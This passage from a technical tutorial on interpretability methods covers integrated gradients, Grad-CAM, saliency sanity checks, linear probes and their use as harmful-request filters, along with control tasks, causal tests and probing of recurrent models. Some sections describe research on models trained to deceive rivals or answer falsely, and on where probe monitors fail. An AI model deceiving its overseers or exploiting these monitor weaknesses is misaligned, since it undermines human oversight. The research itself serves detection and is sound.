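In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*, which is the same as the local accuracy of Shapley values. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding more points if the attributions don't sum to roughly f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values need much more computation, because evaluating one random ordering of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 calls to the network.

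Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the features. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the entire line between them. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get no credit even if the classifier relies on them.

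Integrated gradients can still help developers find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. It gave several atoms in the same molecule identical attributions, although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to find a flaw in the architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them.

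### Class activation maps

Class activation maps use the structure of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that shows where in the image its pattern appears. In the original version of the method, the network averages each of its final feature maps to a single number and computes the score for class c as a weighted sum of these averages. Applying the same weights before averaging gives a heatmap,

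M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c A^k(i, j),

where A^k is the k-th feature map and w_k^c is its weight for class c. This works only if the network ends with that averaging step and a linear layer.

Grad-CAM removes this restriction by replacing w_k^c with the average gradient of the class score over all positions in map k. It then sets negative values in the heatmap to zero. Averaging can produce errors. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with an activation of 1, and the gradients there are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM highlights both positions equally, although activation at the second position lowers the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each activation by its own gradient and would return 3 and −1 here.

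Class activation maps depend on the grid of positions in a late feature map, each of which corresponds to a region of the image. A tree or a linear model has no such grid. Transformers have attention weights, which control how much each token's vector takes from the others, and researchers often display these weights as maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites evidence that very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so an attention map may not identify what caused the output.

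### Why gradients don't work on trees

Gradient methods give no useful information about a decision tree because its output is piecewise constant. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) represents a tree as a set of rectangles in feature space, each with a fixed output. For example, a tree might predict 300,000 euros for flats above 70 square metres and 200,000 for all others. Its gradient is 0 at both 69 and 71 square metres, and doesn't exist at 70, where the output jumps. The same is true of a random forest, since an average of piecewise-constant functions is piecewise constant.

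Integrated gradients don't solve this problem. Between a baseline of 50 square metres and a flat of 90, the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so the integral is 0 while the prediction rises by 100,000 euros. The proof of completeness assumes a continuous function, and a tree's function is not continuous. Greater access to the tree would not change the gradient, because the function itself is constant between thresholds. An analyst can learn more by moving the input far enough to cross a threshold, as permutation importance does, or by reading the thresholds directly.

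### Implementation invariance

A method that uses a network's internals may give different explanations for two sets of parameters that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that models with equal outputs on every input must receive identical attributions, a requirement they call *implementation invariance*. Training may arrive at either set of parameters depending on how it was initialised, and they argue that this shouldn't affect the explanation.

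Query-only methods meet this requirement automatically, apart from random variation between runs. Gradients and integrated gradients also meet it, because a gradient is a property of the input-output function. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, meets it too.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, using local rules to divide it among the units. DeepLIFT's rules compare each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input. This avoids the zero gradient in the earlier example, but it replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes. The chain rule doesn't hold for those ratios in general, so the result can depend on the intermediate steps in the network's computation.

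Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks f and g always give the same output. At the input (3, 1), both return 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's standard rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. The scores differ because g subtracts 1 from x₁ inside a ReLU, so DeepLIFT assigns the whole effect of the subtraction to x₁. In f, the subtraction comes later and moves both features' scores closer to zero.

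The same problem can occur in tree models. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that the version of TreeSHAP described above can rank features differently in two trees that compute the same function. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have both a fever and a cough, 40 have neither, and 10 have each symptom alone. Two trees compute Model A's function, but one splits on fever first and the other on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP gives fever 36 points and cough 12 in the first tree, and the reverse in the second. Another version of TreeSHAP, which fills in unknown features from a set of background rows, avoids this problem.

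Whether a violation is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Someone who wants to know why an applicant was refused a loan has good reason to reject an explanation that depends on the order of splits in a tree. But explaining how a network computes its answer requires a method that can distinguish f from g, such as a probe.

### The weight-randomisation test

Implementation invariance concerns models that compute the same function. An explanation should also change when the function changes substantially. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and comparing the saliency maps before and after. If the maps barely change, they can't help a developer debug what the network has learned.

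The largest network in the test was Inception v3, an image classifier. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its parameters in 17 stages, from the output layer back to the input, and also randomised one layer at a time. They repeated the experiment on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps using rank correlations and two measures of visual similarity.

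Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM heatmap, failed in the same way. Both methods need the network's weights and activations, yet their maps were almost independent of what the network had learned, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an explanation depends on them.

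Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and the correlation between the absolute values of the scores remained high. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Someone who looked only at the map could easily mistake the outline for evidence about the model.

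Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training data. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation nevertheless assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The paper compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model. It also shows that a network with one convolutional layer can produce similar pictures because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes at edges.

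Later work questioned how much the test shows about a method in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Its modified test used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both produced visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either method. This doesn't overturn the 2018 results for ordinary photographs, but it suggests an explanation for them. When one object dominates the image, a map of its edges can look very similar to a map of the evidence a classifier uses. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also criticises tests that randomise a network from the output layer downwards.

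Researchers have continued to use the test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer-based image classifier and found that the saliency maps changed widely as the weights were randomised. This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so the paper goes too far in taking it as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. A method that used the weights to generate random noise would also pass the test.

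## How does a probe work, and where do the model's parameters enter?

A researcher fits a probe by training a small classifier on a neural network's activations while leaving the network's parameters unchanged. The researcher can train it to predict any property that people can label, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request.

### The probing procedure

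Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a fairly typical procedure to build probes that detect harmful requests. The procedure starts with a property to detect and a set of labelled inputs. Tsatsos used XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Many of the safe prompts include alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", so a probe can't succeed just by detecting words like "kill".

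The researcher then runs the model on each prompt and records the activations at one layer. In a transformer, the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t is

h_ℓ,t(x; θ) = e_t + u_1,t + u_2,t + … + u_ℓ,t,

where x is the prompt, θ stands for the model's parameters, e_t is the vector for the token itself and u_i,t is what layer i adds. Every term on the right depends on θ. A prompt has many tokens, but the probe needs a single vector, so Tsatsos averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting h(x; θ) is a list of 4,096 numbers.

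Some coordinates have much larger values than others. To stop them from dominating, Tsatsos standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe itself is a logistic regression, which computes a score

s(x) = w·h(x; θ) + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

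−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖²/(2C),

where yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one. The last term penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. Without a penalty, many different probes could fit the training labels perfectly, because there are 4,096 weights and at most 450 prompts. After training, the researcher can divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjust b, which gives a probe with identical scores that reads the raw activations.

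The test has to use prompts that the probe hasn't seen. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training groups, since choosing the layer that does best on the test prompts would inflate the result. The average AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 for the four base models.

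AUC measures only how well the scores rank the prompts. To act as a filter, the probe also needs a threshold. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, but this isn't always a good cut-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data. This error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. A threshold may also fail on new data. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, depending on the model.

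### Other kinds of probe

The simplest alternative to logistic regression is a difference-of-means probe. Its weight vector is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other:

w = mean of h over unsafe prompts − mean of h over safe prompts.

If the averages are (3, 5) and (1, 4), w is their difference, (2, 1). Subtracting averages requires no optimisation, so Tsatsos used this method to compare all the layers before fitting a logistic regression at the chosen one. Unlike logistic regression, the method ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class and any correlations between coordinates.

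Other variants change how the probe combines the tokens. In the table, h₁ to h_n are the activations for a prompt's n tokens, q and v are additional weight vectors the probe learns, and each score has an offset b.

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | (1/n) Σ_j w·h_j |
| Moving average | The largest E_j, where E_j = 0.5 w·h_j + 0.5 E_(j−1) and E₀ = 0 |
| Attention-pooled | Σ_j a_j (v·h_j), where a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_i exp(q·h_i) |
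| Max-pooled (MultiMax) | Σ_k max_j (v_k·h_j), with several vectors v_k |

Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains ten harmful ones that each score 5, while the rest score −1. Mean pooling gives −0.94, so the probe misses the attack. An attention-pooled probe can give the harmful tokens more weight. If q·h_j is 3 for these tokens and 0 for the others, the score rises to about 0.01. But in a prompt of 10,000 tokens with the same ten harmful tokens, the score would be −0.88, because the other tokens have most of the weight. Max pooling with one vector gives 5 in both cases, but every additional harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm.

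Kramár and colleagues developed MultiMax because mean-pooled and attention-pooled probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks hidden in very long ones. In their versions of the attention-pooled and max-pooled probes, a small neural network transforms each token's activations before the probe combines them. Such probes vary with their random starting weights, so the team trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

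### Where the fitted probe depends on the model

All of these probes are functions of h, and h depends on the model's parameters. For a network with one layer, h = σ(Wx + c), and the full formula for the probe's score is

s(x) = w·σ(Wx + c) + b.

The probe's seventeenth weight multiplies whatever the seventeenth row of W computes. In another model, that row may compute something unrelated, so the same weight would multiply the wrong quantity. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples, but the probe receives those examples only after W and c have transformed them.

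The model's width determines how many weights the probe has. Tsatsos's probe for Llama-3.1-8B had 4,096 weights, while the one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 3,584. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B each needed 5,120. A probe with 4,096 weights can't produce a score from 5,120 activations. The two larger Qwen models have the same width, so a probe for one would run on the other, but their coordinates don't necessarily have the same meaning.

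A model's depth limits which layers a probe can use. Tsatsos settled on layer 40 for Qwen2.5-14B, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B has only 28 layers. Even within one model, the best layer can be uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the layer chosen in the eight rounds of testing ranged from 12 to 23. The Hugging Face library also complicates the choice, because it applies an extra normalisation step to the last layer's activations but not to those of other layers.

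The tokeniser and prompt format determine which positions the probe reads. Two tokenisers can split the same sentence differently, so the last eight tokens may cover different words. Chat models usually wrap a request in a template with special markers, so some of the last eight tokens may be markers instead of the user's words. Tsatsos avoided this by giving every model the raw text without a template. In other studies, the probe reads only the final token of the prompt, just before the model produces its answer.

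The right threshold depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose w·h is 3 for a harmless prompt and b is −4, so the score is −1 and the prompt passes. If another model has the same activations multiplied by two, w·h is 6 and the score is 2, so the probe flags the prompt. The ranking of prompts doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't either. A good AUC on a new model therefore doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works.

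### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the property. In the loan-scoring network described earlier, a probe would identify the applicant's sex perfectly, although sex has no effect on the score. High accuracy may not even be strong evidence about the activations, because a powerful probe can learn the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this second problem. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model released in 2018. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real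 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, and it could memorise nearly all the random ones. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered its accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

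Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe with both tasks.

This also suggests a weakness of the method. A random tag is still a function of the word, and the activations contain information about the word, so a probe's success on the control task is partly due to the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

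Researchers still use control tasks but don't always build them the same way. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as random labels for inputs, but Hewitt and Liang gave the same word the same tag every time. This matters because if each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, so every accurate probe would look selective.

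*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

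Another option is to make the probe smaller, so that it has little room to memorise examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that a probe for the concept of ambition was still at least 75% accurate with 40 weights instead of 4,096.

### Description length and untrained networks

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also counts how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this until the receiver has all n labels. The total length is

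L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels and p_θᵢ is the probe after round i. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 1 bit if the probability was 0.5. The code is short when the probe can learn the task from a few examples.

On ELMo's word embeddings, which come before its first layer, a large probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags had a description length, the number of bits needed to send them, of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

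They also compared ELMo with an untrained version of itself, which kept the word embeddings but had random weights in every later layer. A probe for parts of speech reached 95.7% accuracy on the untrained network, against 97.8% on the trained one and 91.3% on the embeddings alone. Random layers still mix information from neighbouring words, which is enough for fairly high accuracy. Description length separated the two networks more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the untrained first layer and 192 for the trained one.

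The method can be wrong. Voita and Titov also tested a second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The two codes usually agreed, but they disagreed at the second layer on coreference, which is whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There, the first code was shorter for the trained network, but the second was slightly shorter for the untrained network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8.

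Untrained baselines require a new probe for each network, because weights fitted to the trained model's coordinates would be meaningless in a random one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of three randomly initialised networks. Each probe has to locate an artificial signal in its network's activations, and the researchers scale the signal to the typical size of those activations. In a related test on a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy rose from 18.3% before the model was trained to 76.9% after 8.4 billion training tokens, so its success depended on what the model had learned.

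### Labels that coincide

Comparing a probe against control tasks and untrained networks doesn't test whether the labels identify the intended property. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied models that should reveal a secret bit to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two, however accurate it is.

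With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the required answer add up to 1. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC for truth of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 at the same layer, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model no longer represented the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so different labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret bit, and the probe may only have detected a copy of it.

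Training data can matter even when the model's parameters stay the same. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes under one of those instructions. The first, refitted to ally conversations under that instruction, had an AUC of 0.080 for truth in rival conversations. The second, fitted under a different instruction, had an AUC of 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, so the usual held-out test would not have revealed the difference.

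### Causal tests

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and observe the output. The simplest test deletes the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and then lets the model continue from h′. A large drop in the model's performance seems to show that it needed the property, and no drop that it didn't.

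*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion often leaves the property in place. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though y is still there. If they use the second, the model's output doesn't change even though the model needs y. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, new probes trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 with a new probe after it.

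A stronger test repeatedly fits probes and deletes their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as *amnesic probing*. Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison, since removing a large part of the activations can damage a model regardless of what that part encodes. On two tasks that require tracking a changing state, deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed 78–98% of the models' advantage over guessing in nine of ten settings, while random deletion removed at most 3.9%. The models did depend on these representations, even though deleting a single direction had little effect.

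The stronger test also has limits. In larger pretrained models, it often reached its maximum of 256 directions while the probes still performed above chance. It also removes only information that a linear probe can read. One small model still solved the task after the test removed all such information.

A probe's fitting method can also determine whether its direction has any effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted linear regressions that predict a person's birth year from the activations of Llama-2-7B. For each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

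w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with birth year, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose two components both have a covariance of 0.001, but one has a variance of 1 and the other 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.001 and 10, so the component that hardly varies dominates the probe. With λ/n set to 0.01, its weight falls to about 0.1. Jiang notes a related problem with standardisation, because dividing a weight by a tiny standard deviation can make the raw direction point along an axis the model barely uses.

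Emneby and colleagues tested each direction by copying its value from one person's activations to another's and checking whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. The unpenalised probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically to change the output. On Llama, testing on held-out data would have shown that the unpenalised probe was bad. On a toy transformer, though, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one and still had no effect when used to intervene. The researchers chose the penalty using intervention results, so tuning only for accuracy may not work as well. Their theory also doesn't cover logistic regression, which most probes use.

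Probes can be almost perfectly accurate on two models that respond differently when their activations are changed. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of two image-and-text models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along one direction had the intended spatial effect in Chameleon-7B but not in BAGEL.

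Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly they influence the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both measures. Deleting 16 shared features changed the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Some difference was inevitable because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the output. When the researchers selected features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features.

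### Random forests and nearest neighbours

A random forest has nothing directly equivalent to h(x; θ), because the only intermediate result in each tree is the node the input has reached. A nearest-neighbour model has even less to probe, since it just stores the training examples and predicts from those closest to the new input.

For a forest, the best substitute for activations is *leaf membership*. An analyst lists every leaf in every tree and writes 1 for the leaves an input reaches and 0 for the others. A forest of 500 trees with 64 leaves each gives a list of 32,000 numbers, 500 of which are 1. The analyst can then train a logistic regression on these lists, as with activations, for example to test whether the leaves of a house-price model reveal which flats have a balcony.

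Leaf membership resembles a neural network's last hidden layer, because a regression forest's prediction is a weighted sum of the list:

f(x) = (1/T) Σ_leaf v_leaf · [1 if x reaches the leaf, otherwise 0],

where T is the number of trees and v_leaf is the value stored in each leaf. But a forest has no sequence of layers to compare, and the fitted probe is useless after retraining, because the new trees have different leaves.

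For a nearest-neighbour model, an analyst could use the distances from an input to the stored examples. These reveal little about what the model has learned. For any two stored examples a and b,

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² − 2x·(a − b),

which is a linear function of the input x. With enough varied examples, a linear probe on the squared distances can therefore reconstruct every input feature. If it detects a balcony, it may only be reading information that was already in the input.

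## How must probing change from one neural architecture to another?

Researchers can probe any neural network, but architectures arrange their activations differently, and some have parts that others lack. For each new architecture, researchers must therefore decide which numbers to record and how to turn them into a vector.

### Where a probe can attach

In a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of feature maps instead of a single vector. If a layer has 512 maps of 7 × 7 positions, a researcher can probe all 25,088 numbers, average each map to get 512 numbers, or take the 512 numbers at one position. Averaging keeps information from the whole image but discards where things are, while a single position covers only one region.

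A transformer has one residual-stream vector per token at each layer. The last token's vector can contain information from the whole prompt, because attention copies information from earlier tokens. However, the transformer stores separate numbers for every earlier token instead of a compressed summary of the text, so its memory grows as the text gets longer.

Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV do keep a summary, called the *recurrent state*. Its size is fixed, and each layer updates its own state after every token. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write Mamba's update in a form equivalent to

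S_t = e^(Δ_t A) S_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t, with output y_t = C_t · S_t,

where x_t is the current token's vector and S_t is the state. A controls how fast old information decays, B_t what the layer writes, and C_t what it reads. The gate Δ_t sets the balance between old and new. If A is −1, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, and a gate of 3 keeps 5%. Mamba also has a residual stream, but it has no attention heads.

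A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer whose layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and the layer's output is

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for experts the router didn't choose. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and GPT-OSS-20B uses 4 of 32.

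| Architecture | What a probe can read | What it summarises | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Feature maps | The whole image or one region | Tokens, attention heads |
| Transformer | Residual stream | One token and its context | A fixed-size state |
| Mamba, RWKV | Residual stream | One token and its context | Attention heads |
| | Recurrent state | All the text so far, compressed | |
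| Mixture-of-experts transformer | Residual stream | One token and its context | A fixed-size state |
| | Router scores | How well each expert suits the token | |
| | Neurons in one expert | Only tokens sent to that expert | |

### Steering recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of whether interpretability tools built for transformers work on recurrent models. The first tool was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. They calculated each layer's vector in the same way as the weights of a difference-of-means probe, by subtracting the mean activation for answers that don't show a behaviour from the mean for answers that do. The answers came from two-way multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether the model would consent to a change in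 how it speaks. They took the activations at the position of the answer letter.

One study compared the effects of steering in Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data, and in RWKV-v5 7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering had the largest effect in the middle layers of all four models. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and barely affected some behaviours, including sycophancy. RWKV often responded less than Llama 2, but more consistently. These figures come from the best layer for each setting, so a fixed layer would usually give smaller effects.

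Paulo and colleagues also calculated the same difference of means from the recurrent states, and adding it to the state changed the models' behaviour too. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects weren't additive, possibly because changing the activations already changes the state.

State steering can also need fewer interventions, because a change to the state persists, while ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it once, just before the response. The model then told a story in French about dogs. The procedure still has to fit the form of the model's state, which is a vector in RWKV version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5.

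### The tuned lens

The second tool shows which token a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Its simpler version, the *logit lens*, treats the residual stream as if the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U.

Here h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score for each token. The *tuned lens* first adjusts the intermediate vector:

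TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

To build the tuned lens, researchers train a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer so that the resulting probabilities resemble the model's final ones. The lens is therefore a set of probes whose labels come from the model itself.

These formulas rely on the residual stream, in which an intermediate vector is an unfinished version of the final one, and do not require attention layers. Specifically, the method relies on *pre-norm residual blocks*, which normalise the input to each update but not the sum. Mamba, RWKV and almost all recent transformers have them. The original transformer normalised the sum after every addition, and Paulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method suits that design. The idea came partly from Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on convolutional networks, which used linear probes to extract predictions from intermediate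 layers of ResNet image classifiers.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers.

But the early layers of Mamba looked different. Mamba has *tied embeddings*, meaning it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into token scores. In the first layers, the residual stream still consists mostly of the current token's vector e_t, so the score for token j is roughly e_t · e_j, which is usually highest for the current token. Both lenses therefore show the input token instead of a prediction for the next one, and their perplexity is high. The other models in the comparison didn't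 have tied embeddings, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of recurrence.

### Probes on models trained to answer falsely

For the third test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B separately on each of 11 question-answering tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream for easy Alice prompts, then tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard Bob prompts.

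Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and difference-of-means probes had 0.78 and 0.75. Four other methods also did slightly better on Mamba. (For one of them, the paper's summary lists an AUC of 0.52 on BTLM, but the individual task results average 0.71.) On questions about authors, Mamba's own answers to the hard Bob prompts had an AUC of 0.21 for predicting the truth, while a difference-of-means probe had 0.82.

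The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Logistic regression on Mamba scored 0.97 for sentiment but 0.46 for modular addition. The fine-tuned model itself scored only 0.59 on modular addition even with Alice in the prompt, so it had little knowledge for a probe to detect.

Paulo and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that combines the probe scores from every layer and measures how far a new prompt lies from the easy Alice prompts. It distinguished hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts with an AUC of 0.76–0.82 on Mamba and 0.81–0.85 on BTLM.

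All three tools worked on recurrent models, though not equally well for every behaviour or task. The researchers calculated new vectors and trained new lenses and probes for each model, so the results show that the procedures work across architectures, but not that a tool fitted to one model works on another.

| Procedure | What it relies on | What the researcher refits |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream steering | A vector that later layers use | Steering vector, layer and strength |
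| State steering | A recurrent state | State difference and strength |
| Tuned lens | Pre-norm residual blocks | A_ℓ and b_ℓ for every layer |
| Truth probe | Activations at a chosen layer | Weights and offset |

### Probing the recurrent state

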